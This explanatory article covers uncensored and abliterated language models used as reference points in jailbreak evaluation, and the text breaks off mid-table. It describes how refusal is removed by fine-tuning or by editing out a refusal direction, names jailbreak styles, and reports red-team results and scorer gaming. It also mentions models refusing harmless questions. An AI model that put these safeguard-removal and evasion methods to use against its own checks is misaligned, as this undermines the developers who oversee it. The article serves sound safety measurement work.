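# Uncensored language models as reference points for measuring harmful output

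## What is an uncensored model, and why measure harm against one?

An uncensored language model is one that seldom or never refuses harmful requests. Some of these models were never trained to refuse, and others stopped refusing after someone retrained or edited them. Researchers who test AI safeguards compare safeguarded models with uncensored ones because a vague or mistaken answer to a dangerous question may result from a working safeguard or from the model's lack of ability. An uncensored model, ideally a version of the same one, gives the evaluator some idea of how detailed and realistic the answer would be without safeguards.

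### How a model comes to refuse

A large language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of writing through the model and adjusts its numerical parameters, or weights, until it predicts well which word or word fragment comes next. The resulting model continues the text it is given, with no settled habit of answering questions or declining them. Its weights contain whatever it learned about chemistry or computer security, along with everything else it learned.

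Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant, and this is usually when the model learns to refuse. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, define refusal as returning a non-informative response to a query. A common way to train refusal into the weights is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

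Many developers also add filters around the model, which are separate classifiers that check the user's request, the model's answer or both, and block what they flag. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair built at the AI company Anthropic. The output filter scores an answer while the model is still writing it and can stop it partway. In automated tests, the filtered system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that the developers had held back from training, compared with 14% for the same model without filters. The filters also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The term "safeguards" covers both the model's trained habit of refusing and the filters, and much confusion about uncensored models comes from overlooking one of the two.

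A jailbreak is a way of prompting a safeguarded model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Known methods include translating the request into a language with little training data, presenting it as part of a fictional story, and having a second model rephrase it repeatedly. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025) estimated that sophisticated attackers succeed around half the time when given ten attempts.

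### What attack success rate counts

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which it is judged to succeed. This rate depends heavily on who or what does the judging. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight jailbreaks against three small open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter), using 50 harmful requests. They scored the answers in three ways. A keyword search counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier gave each answer a risk score. A language-model judge rated whether each answer was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

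Translation into low-resource languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) by keyword search, but in only 4 of 150 (2.7%) by the language-model judge. The researchers found that 31 of one model's 50 final answers simply translated the request back into English, which was neither a refusal nor any help. The judge was not always the strictest of the three procedures, since a jailbreak based on nested fiction scored 37.3% with the judge and zero with the classifier. Only independent labels for individual answers would show which procedure was wrong.

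Repeated attempts also raise the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues count a request as broken if any of several attempts succeeds. If each independent attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance grows to about 60% over 90 attempts, even though the jailbreak is no better. When they sent one model each request 100 times with no jailbreak, the success rate was 100% by the keyword search and 50% by the judge. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic.

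*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a different unit, the share of responses under attack that a classifier marks as violating, and compares it with the same share for unmodified requests. The comparison helps show how much the attack adds. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the judge counted the model Vicuna's answers to 24% of the plain requests as harmful, so part of any jailbreak's apparent success there would have occurred without it.

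Even with all of these numbers, an evaluator may still not know how much help an attacker received compared with how much the model could have provided. Measuring that requires a model that answers without refusing.

### Which models people call uncensored

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) define an uncensored model as any language model that lacks proper content filtering and ethical safeguards and can therefore produce harmful content. They found more than 11,000 on one hosting site. The definition includes models with quite different histories, and those differences matter a good deal to anyone using the models to measure harm.

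The clearest examples of uncensored models are base models, which have only been through pretraining. They have not been trained to refuse requests, so they don't. Lin and colleagues count Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model with over 19 million downloads, as uncensored for this reason. However, a base model can be a poor guide to what an assistant would write, because it hasn't been trained to answer questions.

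Developers train helpful-only models to be helpful without training them to refuse, and usually keep them for internal work. Bowen and colleagues point out that developers often train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, so the public model may never have had an earlier, helpful-only stage that could be saved. In that case, the developer has to make a helpful-only version specially for testing.

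Outside the companies, people make uncensored models from open-weight ones. Community fine-tunes are trained further on conversations stripped of refusals. Abliterated models have their weights edited, without further training, to suppress an internal signal linked to refusal. Lin and colleagues separate both from models trained on toxic material to make them better at producing it. Evaluators should do the same, because a model with extra training for a harmful task may have learned things the original lacked, in which case its answers are weak evidence of what the original could have done.

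The remaining kind, a model with only its outer filters switched off, is hardly uncensored. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable, for general use, has extra safeguards in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, for vetted users, has looser ones. At one point the card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards". Yet in a test of 61 malicious requests to a coding agent, each run ten times without the additional production safeguards, its training still led it to refuse 90.3% of the time. Using it as the reference for those requests would mean comparing jailbroken answers mostly with refusals.

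### A matter of degree and of subject

Even models built to comply do not always do so. Anthropic reports that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks, though the company did not think this changed its conclusions. Lin and colleagues directly tested a model trained on toxic data and found a response success rate of 92.73%. Developers have often used labels that hide such gaps. When Bowen and colleagues surveyed company disclosures in early 2025, they found Anthropic using a "low-refusal" version without stating how often it refused, and Meta describing tests "without guardrails" in which the models kept refusing. They propose as a minimum standard that a model representing the unsafeguarded case should comply fully with every request it can help with.

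Refusal also varies by subject. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two as one underlying model with different safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, so access to Mythos does not remove safeguards on other subjects. Models can also be made to refuse harmless questions. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) used only a standing instruction to make a model refuse more than 99% of grade-school mathematics questions. Describing a model as "uncensored" is therefore incomplete without saying which requests it answers and how often.

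"Uncensored" describes how a model responds to harmful requests. It does not imply malice, and an uncensored model may be used only for ordinary questions. It also does not imply extra ability, since removing refusals adds no knowledge to the weights. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned models from the Llama 3 family to be helpful-only and found that they refused much less, while their accuracy on multiple-choice chemistry questions stayed about the same.

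An uncensored model can differ from the original in more than its refusals. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares two models with their abliterated versions on economic decisions. The originals never refused in 10,800 decisions, yet the edit still changed how the models decided. It made one less confident and the other more confident. It gave neither any economic skill, and the apparent advantage of the edited versions came from market conditions. This complicates measurement, because the comparison works best when the models differ only in refusal.

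### Willingness and ability

To give a harmful answer, a model must comply with the request and be capable of producing the answer. A refusal rate measures only how often a model declines to comply, so two models with the same rate can differ greatly in what they would produce if they complied.

Anthropic's tests of influence operations are a good example. Each model had to run a deceptive campaign on simulated social media, in one scenario to depress turnout for a candidate and in another to inflame social divisions. The fully trained models refused, so on refusals alone they looked equally safe. The helpful-only versions took part, and their median scores at the hardest level spread out:

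| Helpful-only version | Turnout scenario (out of 32) | Division scenario (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The helpful-only Opus 5 would attempt such an operation when asked, but in July 2026 Anthropic judged it to be well below the capability needed to run one by itself. Two months later, Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for manipulation risk. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the scores were near the test's ceiling and the targets were simulated users rather than people. That is a fair reservation about the threshold, but the models still differed in ways that nobody could have seen from refusals.

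The same problem arises with a jailbroken model that does answer. Suppose, for example, that a developer trains a model to refuse all questions about baking bread, and a tester gets round the refusal and receives three steps: mix flour and water, wait, bake. A keyword search would score this as a success, but the answer is thin. The model may contain little information about bread, the refusal training may still be suppressing the detail, or the odd wording of the jailbreak may have spoiled the answer.

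The tester then puts the question plainly to an uncensored version of the same model. If it gives flour weights, water temperatures and proving times, a lack of knowledge no longer plausibly explains the missing detail, so the safeguard or the jailbreak must be responsible, though the comparison does not show which. If it gives the same three steps, the tester has good reason to think that the model had little more detail to give.

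Nikolić and colleagues argue that nobody can measure how much ability a jailbreak destroys without a baseline from the model before it learned to refuse. They used questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, so that nobody had to judge dangerous text. All the jailbreaks they tried got past the refusals on mathematics, but the worst cut accuracy by up to 92% relative to the original model. They call this loss the jailbreak tax. The best jailbreaks reduced accuracy little or not at all, which suggests that the models still had the ability after learning to refuse.

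Ordinary scoring practice can obscure whether a model is unwilling or unable to answer. For factual questions, the judge instructions in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) give "I don't know" and a policy refusal the same label. This is reasonable for recording whether the model answered, but the label can't distinguish ignorance from a safeguard. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) records the two separately and classes a response that only says the model is unable to answer as a non-refusal. It also warns that the absence of an explicit refusal does not show that the model is willing to comply.

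What a developer should do depends on both quantities. Bowen and colleagues set them out as a grid:

| | Refuses dangerous requests reliably | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Likely safe to release, even with open weights | Perhaps safe now; later models need stronger safeguards |
| **Dangerous ability found** | Perhaps safe behind a controlled interface; keep the weights secure | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

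The researchers tried the grid on four models from 2024. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had similar chemistry knowledge, with accuracy of 70 to 75%, but o1 complied with only 10 to 15% of 39 dangerous questions, while GPT-4o complied with half. If 60% accuracy is too high, GPT-4o falls in the bottom right cell and o1 in the bottom left. They had no uncensored versions of these models, so they estimated ability from multiple-choice questions mild enough for the public versions to answer. This is a clever workaround, but picking the right option from four is very different from writing a full, usable answer.

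### Three uses for an uncensored model

One use of an uncensored model is to judge how detailed a jailbroken model's answers are. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that gets highly detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a field, in effect turning the model into a version without safeguards, so the unrestricted model's answers are the natural standard for comparison. The researchers invited 405 people to try to make a filtered model answer ten forbidden questions, and estimated the total effort at more than 3,000 hours. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of the unrestricted model, and none answered more than six with a similar level of detail. For this purpose, the reference model, which is the uncensored model that evaluators compare others with, should be as close as possible to the model under test. A much stronger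 one would make any jailbroken answer seem to lack detail.

Uncensored models are also useful for testing judges, the models or classifiers that score how harmful an answer is. Testing whether a judge recognises harmful answers requires answers already known to be harmful, and safeguarded models produce few. Sharma and colleagues had a similar need when training their filters, so they had a helpful-only model write harmful and harmless answers, then screened out the refusals. For testing judges, variety and correct labels matter much more than likeness to any particular model. The labels still need checking, since an uncensored model can produce fluent nonsense.

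The third use is to estimate what a model could do without safeguards, which involves no comparison with jailbroken answers. Anthropic took several of its scores on chemical and biological risk from an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1, because refusals would have lowered them. Release decisions depend on tests of this type. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. A high score from an uncensored model shows that the ability exists, but a low score is harder to interpret because better prompting or tools might have raised it. Bowen and colleagues therefore treat such results as a lower bound on the risk.

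## How are uncensored models made, and what does that change?

Developers can make an uncensored model by leaving refusal out of the training, training it away afterwards or editing the weights. Each method can also change other things, so whether the model differs from its safeguarded counterpart only in refusing less depends on how it was made.

### Leaving refusal training out

Post-training for a helpful-only model never rewards refusals, so nobody has to remove them afterwards and risk damaging the model. But the helpful-only model and the public one go through separate post-training, so if one gives fuller answers, the cause may be any difference between the two runs.

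Some models lack refusal training because their makers had other goals. The developers of Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open-weight assistant, trained it on preference comparisons without explicit attention to safety. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) applied an editing tool to eight models. Zephyr was the most compliant afterwards, refusing 2 of 100 harmful requests. It may have had little refusal to remove, which is a simpler explanation than Young's suggestion that this style of training is especially easy to undo.

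A model may still refuse requests even when refusal is left out of its post-training. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that some models, including the Qwen family, refuse harmful requests straight after pretraining. They suspect that the developers had already mixed in some safety training. An evaluator who uses a base model as the reference therefore still has to test it for refusals.

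### Training without refusals

A model trained on conversations in which the assistant always answers will tend to answer. The developer Eric Hartford popularised this approach in 2023. Hartford removed the refusals and moralising answers from the conversations used to train an assistant named WizardLM, then trained a base model on the rest to produce WizardLM-Uncensored. Later that year, Hartford filtered a different collection in a similar way to train the Dolphin models.

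Further training can also remove refusal from a finished assistant. But if the training examples contain harmful answers, the resulting model is a weaker reference point for the same reason as a model trained on toxic material.

Zhao and Dong (2025), in *Jinx*, released a set of uncensored models for research, made from ten open-weight models in the DeepSeek, Qwen and gpt-oss families. They wanted to give outside researchers the kind of model that large companies use internally. If a safeguarded model's harmful output resembles that of Jinx, they argue, its safety training has failed and deserves a closer look. They call the models helpful-only, although they removed the safety constraints from finished assistants, using what they describe as a relatively simple recipe. These are their results for three of the Qwen models, before and after:

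| Original model | Refused, of 100 harmful requests | Graduate-level science questions correct | Mathematics problems correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 0% | 57.6% → 51.5% | 75.0% → 63.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86% → 0% | 60.3% → 59.1% | 81.6% → 81.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89% → 0% | 66.9% → 62.6% | 87.1% → 80.1% |

Zhao and Dong describe the loss of ability as minor. That is fair for the 14B model but generous for the 8B one, which lost nearly 12 points in mathematics, although a gap of that size is uncertain on a test of only 64 problems. They did not score the harmful answers for accuracy or detail, so the zeros show only that the models do not refuse.

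### Editing out a direction

Abliteration grew out of research into how refusal works inside a model. As a language model reads a request, each layer holds its working state as a long list of numbers called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the change from one state to another has a direction.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average internal state on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones to get a candidate "refusal direction". Removing the part of the state along this direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because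 yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore seemed both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

Abliteration permanently changes a model's weights to get the same effect as removing the refusal direction while the model runs. Without further training, the edited model learns nothing new. That makes it attractive as a reference, because any difference from the original must come from the edit or from how someone runs the model.

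An uncensored model's answers can depend heavily on whether it is run with its default system prompt. The edited Llama-2 7B gave answers that a classifier counted as successful on 22.6% of harmful requests with the prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, the prompt made little difference (79.2% with it and 74.8% without).

### One direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues presented their work as an existence proof and noted that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, or might have no simple meaning. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later found, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, further directions that each affect refusal while barely affecting one another, and concluded that several independent mechanisms are at work. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose findings *Minionese* (2026) summarises, separated the signal for recognising harm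 from the signal for refusing. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared eleven kinds of refusal and related non-compliance. Some concerned safety, and others concerned requests that lacked necessary information, asked for something the model cannot do, or treated it as a person. Each kind had its own direction, and typical pairs of directions had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet pushing the model along any of these directions raised refusals in nearly the same way, for both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused.

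The differences showed up again when the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals. Those refusals fell sharply, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests in the non-safety groups. These remaining refusals may not matter to an evaluator, since asking for missing information is hardly a safeguard, but a simple count of refusals will still include them.

Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) point out in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* that whether one direction is enough in practice is a separate question from how many exist. They removed a single direction from GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the largest model in the 2024 study. Refusal rates across seven sets of harmful requests fell from 51–100% to 8–48%. A control edit along a random direction changed almost nothing.

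The remaining refusals were concentrated in certain subjects. On one of the seven sets, the edited model still refused 62% of requests about violence, 50% of those about sexual content and 48% of those about hate, but only 15% of those about illegal goods. The researchers then fitted twelve edits to the resistant subjects alone, removing between one and twelve directions. Refusal on those subjects fell from 99% to between 20% and 47%, and the researchers do not know why the remaining refusals persist.

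### Producing harmful text is a separate mechanism

A model edited so that it never refuses still has to write the harmful answer, and Orgad and colleagues found that this ability depends on largely different weights from refusal. In three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, they set to zero the weights that contributed to harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. These were only five to ten in every million weights. The altered models produced far less harmful content under every jailbreak tested and kept most of their general ability, with the largest loss in following instructions.

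The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger. They also went back to refusing, even when the researchers had started a compliant answer for them. When the researchers removed refusal as well, the models often produced incoherent text in response to harmful requests. Disabling refusal alone left the ability to produce harmful text intact, so either ability could be removed without removing the other.

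The experiment shows that a model can answer every request, score well on ordinary tests and still write nonsense on the one subject an evaluator cares about. It does not show that abliterated models usually fail in this way, because the damage was deliberate and abliteration does not target the same weights. Nonsense answers also would not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. Training on harmful examples largely restored the answers, which suggests that most of the knowledge had survived, although some of the restored answers had the form of harmful content without the substance.

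Orgad and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo 3 7B, through successive stages of training. The weights for producing harmful text became easier to separate from its other weights, especially once the model began learning from preferences between answers. An abliterated model probably keeps much of this reorganisation, while a base model has not undergone it. Two uncensored versions of the same model could therefore give different harmful answers even if neither ever refused.

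Ordinary edited models can also comply with a harmful request without giving a harmful answer. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, collected thousands of their replies to harmful requests. In the main part of the study, one classifier labelled refusals, and a second judged 75.1% of the other replies harmful. The rest may have been evasive, off topic or insubstantial, or the classifiers may have erred. Young also describes a defence under which an edited model stops refusing but answers most hazardous questions with false information.

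### What the edits leave and what they damage

Young's 2026 study is the broadest comparison of edited models with their originals. It covers 42 edited versions of ten open-weight models, which form five pairs of an older and a newer release. The study used a classifier to detect refusals in the replies to 972 harmful requests, almost none of which had been used to make the edits. The edited versions refused between 0.6% and 90% of the requests. Only eight of the 42 refused less than 5%, and one refused slightly more than its original.

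Chance accounts for some of this spread. When Young repeated ten of the edits with a different random starting point, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and in one case by 25.2. Young also limited the search for each edit. One publicly shared version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the requests, while Young's best version refused 14.0%. A high refusal rate after editing is therefore weak evidence that the original model resists editing.

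The difference between the models also depended on the subject of the requests, which an average over all the requests would hide. After edits based on directions, the newer Gemma model kept 49 percentage points more refusals than the older one on requests for malicious code, but 7 points fewer on the four public sets of requests.

Most of the edits did little harm to general ability. The 42 versions' average scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points. At frontier scale, Shi and colleagues found changes of no more than one point on each of four tests, though their general-knowledge sample was small enough that the true drop could be 3.7 points. Three of their four tests were multiple choice, so they are weak evidence about long written answers. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded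 Outputs* comes closer to testing such answers, with 20 harmless chemistry tasks. On its scale, an abliterated Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.81 and the original 0.87.

 That 2026 paper treats the gap as small.

There are large exceptions, though. Young tried a modified edit on Gemma-4-31B that cut refusals by a further 20 percentage points, but it also lowered the model's average ability by 21 points and its score on one coding test by 53. In Young's 2025 comparison, Yi-1.5-9B answered 70.9% of grade-school mathematics problems correctly before editing, 52.1% after editing with one tool, and 72.4% after editing with another. Knowledge scores in that comparison never fell by more than 1.6 points, so a knowledge test alone would have missed the drop in mathematics.

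Makers of edited models often report how much the edit changes the model's prediction of the first word or word fragment of its response to harmless requests. In the 2026 study, this figure did not correlate with lost ability.

At most 0.6% of any version's replies in the main comparison were empty, repetitive or garbled. However, 65.8% of the replies that were not refusals reached the length limit, so nobody knows how they would have ended. Shi and colleagues found that removing more directions tended to leave more replies unfinished, from 2.7% with one direction removed to 20.5% with ten.

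Edits can change tone too. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* studied economic decisions and found that both edited models predicted rising share prices more often than their unedited versions, by 12.2 and 7.4 percentage points. The edited models also wrote longer criticisms of their own decisions and used fewer words expressing doubt. If harmful answers change in the same way, a judge who rewards length or confidence could mistake the new tone for extra detail.

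### Checking a reference model before use

The evaluator should first make sure the original and uncensored versions receive exactly the same text. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, one edited model came with an outdated template for formatting conversations, which garbled its instructions, and the researcher had to discard and repeat the whole run. Standing instructions should also be identical, given their effect on Llama-2.

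Evaluators should count refusals separately for each subject, using enough requests to make the count informative. If a model refuses none of 31 requests, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 11%; with none of 250, it could be about 1.5%. Keyword searches are a poor way to count because edited models often attach a warning to an answer, and the search can count the warning as a refusal. Of 900 replies in Young's 2025 comparison, a keyword search labelled 72.2% as non-refusals and a trained classifier labelled 95.7%. Classifiers can be wrong too, so people should check a sample of the labels.

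The evaluator can check how much ability remains by giving both models the same harmless questions from the relevant field, including some that need long written answers. This check matters because a weakened reference makes a jailbreak look more complete than it is. Suppose a jailbroken Yi solved 52% of the mathematics problems. It would seem to have lost nothing compared with the damaged version of Yi, but 28% of its accuracy compared with the other version.

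Coherence is harder to check with harmless questions, because the kind of damage Orgad and colleagues produced appears mainly in answers to harmful ones. Someone qualified has to read a sample of those answers under secure conditions, and the length limit has to be high enough for the model to finish them. Empty, rambling and unfinished answers should be counted separately from refusals, because they have different causes.

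An uncensored model may be a suitable reference for some subjects but not others. The edited GLM-5.3-Flash refused none of the 31 cybercrime requests in one set, so it could be a reasonable candidate for that subject if its answers are also good enough. It refused 16 of the 26 violence requests in another set, so an evaluator studying violence would need a different reference.

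## How does an uncensored model's answer become a standard for detail?

An uncensored model's answers run to pages of prose, and an evaluator needs a way to measure other answers against them. To test Anthropic's filters, Sharma and colleagues counted how many points of information an answer shared with a helpful-only model's answers to the same question. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have since reused the method.

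### From five answers to a rubric

The researchers asked a helpful-only model each forbidden question without a jailbreak and collected five answers per question. A language model listed the key phrases in each answer and grouped them by topic, typically into 8 to 18 topics. It then merged the five lists into a rubric, a list of points that a full answer to that question would contain.

The instructions for this step largely determine what counts as detail. The rubric leaves out words from the question, so repeating it earns no points, and generally leaves out safety advice and common knowledge. Alternatives that serve the same purpose share one point, while different kinds of measurement, such as a temperature and a duration, get a point each. The rubric normally omits anything that appears in only one or two of the five answers.

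A language model judges the candidate answer and awards one point for each rubric entry it finds. It accepts synonyms and gives no extra points for repetition. If the answer is in code or another language, a model first rewrites it in plain English.

Even the helpful-only answers do not cover the whole rubric. Most cover about two-thirds of it, and the share depends on how open-ended the question is and how sure the model is of its answer. The researchers therefore compare the candidate's score with the average helpful-only score:

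relative detail = candidate's points ÷ average points of the helpful-only answers

### A worked example

Suppose the forbidden question is how to bake a sourdough loaf. Five answers from the helpful-only model yield a rubric with 12 points, including the ratio of flour to water, the amount of salt, the length of the first rise and the oven temperature. The five answers score 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 points on this rubric, an average of 8.

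A jailbroken answer gets 5 points, which is 42% of the rubric but 62.5% of the helpful-only average of 8. It passes a half-detail threshold, which requires half that average, or 4 points, but fails a similar-detail threshold, which requires all 8.

Two of the five helpful-only answers would also fail the similar-detail threshold, because they scored below the average of the five. This matters when the test requires success on every question. An uncensored model that reached its own average 60% of the time, independently on each question, would do so on all ten questions in about 0.6% of attempts. An attacker can pick the best of many answers, which makes the task easier, but "similar detail on every question" is still harder to meet than it sounds. All five answers easily pass the half-detail threshold, so failing it is better evidence that an answer is missing something.

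The researchers calculate the average from the same answers they used to write the rubric. Fresh answers from the uncensored model would probably score a little lower, so the method slightly understates how close a jailbroken answer comes to that model's answers.

The threshold is also rounded up to a whole number of points, so if the helpful-only answers averaged 7 points, "half" would be 4 points, or 57% of that average.

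### What the attackers achieved

Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 of the 405 people invited to attack the filtered model were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. Their central estimate is that these participants spent 4,720 hours in total. The participants submitted 113 reports, each presenting a jailbreak and the answers it produced to the ten questions. The researchers excluded 28 reports that were not applicable, concerned the wrong subject or had a later version, and analysed the other 85.

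No report reached half detail on all ten questions, but nine reached it on more than six. None matched the helpful-only average on more than five questions, and pooling each person's reports raised the best total only to six.

The questions differed greatly in difficulty. Only four reports reached half detail on the hardest question, while more than 30 did on the easiest, so a different set of ten questions could have given a noticeably different result. The researchers recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

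The prize rules probably affected the scores as well. Anthropic paid for each answer that reached half detail, up to $15,000 per report, so participants had no financial reason to improve an answer beyond that. This may partly explain why few answers were fully detailed. On the other hand, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once, while a real attacker without expert knowledge would get no such feedback.

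The filters in this trial were also far too strict for a public product, since they refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The study reports far fewer refusals for a later version, but these participants did not attack that version.

In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions, and four participants got detailed answers to all eight, according to Anthropic's announcement of the study. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline. The universal one is presumably the jailbreak that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) reports for the first generation of filters.

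The demonstration used a simpler scoring method, in which Claude compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards and decided whether the two shared enough detail. Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question, although rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of all results.

### What half the detail is worth

A threshold of half is a convention, and its practical meaning depends on how much a half-detailed answer would help someone. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model of a process with many steps, all of which must succeed. In their model, a person completes a step 95% of the time with an answer as detailed as the helpful-only model's, and 50% of the time with half that detail. Based on their most successful participant, they assume that an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest, which gives an average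 chance of 77% of completing a step.

Over 50 steps the difference compounds. The chance of finishing falls by a factor of (0.95 ÷ 0.77)^50, or about 36,000, and the researchers' own simulation gives a median reduction by a factor of about 100,000. They present this as an illustration, and it should be read only as one, because the result depends heavily on the assumption that half the detail gives a 50% chance of completing a step. If that chance were 80%, the same calculation would give a factor of only about 26. The illustration also treats the steps as independent and ignores the possibility of a person noticing a mistake and asking again.

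### Scoring points without answering the question

The researchers read the highest-scoring reports and found that participants had mostly exploited the scoring. None of the successes used the well-known universal jailbreaks, which keep the harmful request explicit. Two other approaches were common.

One method was to reword the question until it was nearly harmless. In the bread example, a participant might ask for a technical account of how cooks make dough from flour, without mentioning sourdough. The answer would earn several points for mentioning kneading, resting times and oven temperatures, but it might never explain how to keep a starter alive, which is essential for making sourdough.

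The other factor was length. The judge adds points for what it finds and takes none away for what is wrong or irrelevant, so a sprawling answer has more chances to score. Under its instructions, the judge must credit even a point buried in unrelated text. This rule is useful because an attacker could hide a real answer inside a story, but it also rewards padding.

Sharma and colleagues give two examples of submitted answers to the same question. These scored 5 and 8 points out of 12, while one helpful-only answer scored 10. Although the better submission's score was fairly close, the researchers judged both submissions less useful than the helpful-only answer because they described general techniques without the details needed to make them work in the particular case. They concluded that the evaluation, rather than the filters, had been the weakest part of the setup.

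This kind of exploitation raises scores, so it strengthens the finding that nobody reached half detail on all ten questions. But it also makes the other counts less reliable. For example, some of the nine reports that passed more than six questions may contain much less real help than their scores suggest.

### Why the helpful-only model scored only 16%

The researchers later ran a random 10% of the contest prompts on the helpful-only model and several safeguarded versions. They counted an answer as a success if it had at least half the detail of the reference answer.

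| Version | Prompts that reached half detail |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and a filter on requests | 2% |
| Safety training and filters on requests and answers | 0.5% |

The model with no safeguards failed on 84% of the participants' prompts, even though its own answers to the plain questions had set the standard. The researchers think the prompts scored badly because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters. A model asked about dough in general will write about dough in general, whether or not it has safeguards.

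The full system's 0.5% success rate should therefore be compared with the helpful-only model's 16%. Most of the prompts would have failed even without the safeguards, so the safeguards can't be credited with stopping 99.5% of them. They cut the success rate by about 97%, and nearly all of that reduction came from the filters.

The same caution applies to the score of a single answer. An evaluator can separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the jailbreak's wording by also giving the jailbreak prompt to the uncensored model:

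candidate ÷ reference = (candidate ÷ uncensored model on the same prompt) × (uncensored model on the same prompt ÷ reference)

In the bread example, the candidate scored 5 and the reference averaged 8. If the uncensored model also scores 5 when given the jailbreak prompt, the prompt's wording accounts for the whole 3-point loss. If it scores 8 instead, the safeguards account for the loss. The original ratio is 62.5% in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

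### A lower threshold for the automated tests

Sharma and colleagues dealt with this problem before running the automated tests of the improved filters. They built a large set of jailbreak prompts around ten questions about chemical weapons and discarded those that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. They also discarded prompts whose answers differed too much from the answer to the original question. The remaining prompts could therefore get a relevant harmful answer if no safeguard blocked them.

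They also lowered the threshold to a quarter of the helpful-only average, with a minimum of two points. In the bread example, an answer could reach the threshold of 2 points out of 12 by mentioning salt and an oven temperature. The researchers added a final judge to keep such answers from counting. It used the original question, the answer and the rubric score to decide whether the answer really addressed the question. A separate check removed refusals. The contest had not used the final judge, and the researchers found that adding it reduced the number of harmless answers wrongly marked as harmful.

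A lower threshold makes the test harder for the filters because weaker answers also count as failures of the defence. Under these rules, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model with safety training alone, compared with 14% for a closely related model in the table above. The prompts and threshold differed between the two tests, so neither figure is a general measure of how easily these models can be jailbroken.

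In these tests, the researchers also used helpful-only answers to check whether a filter that stops an answer partway might act only after the important part has appeared. They cut each blocked answer at the point where the filter would have stopped it and had a language model compare the fragment with a helpful-only answer. Out of 10,000 attempts, 117 produced fragments that were already harmful.

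### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept the rubrics and the half-detail threshold when they tested Anthropic's newer filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. This time there were eight questions. The researchers called a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it reached half detail on more than five of them, and they compared four systems by how often participants found one:

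| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
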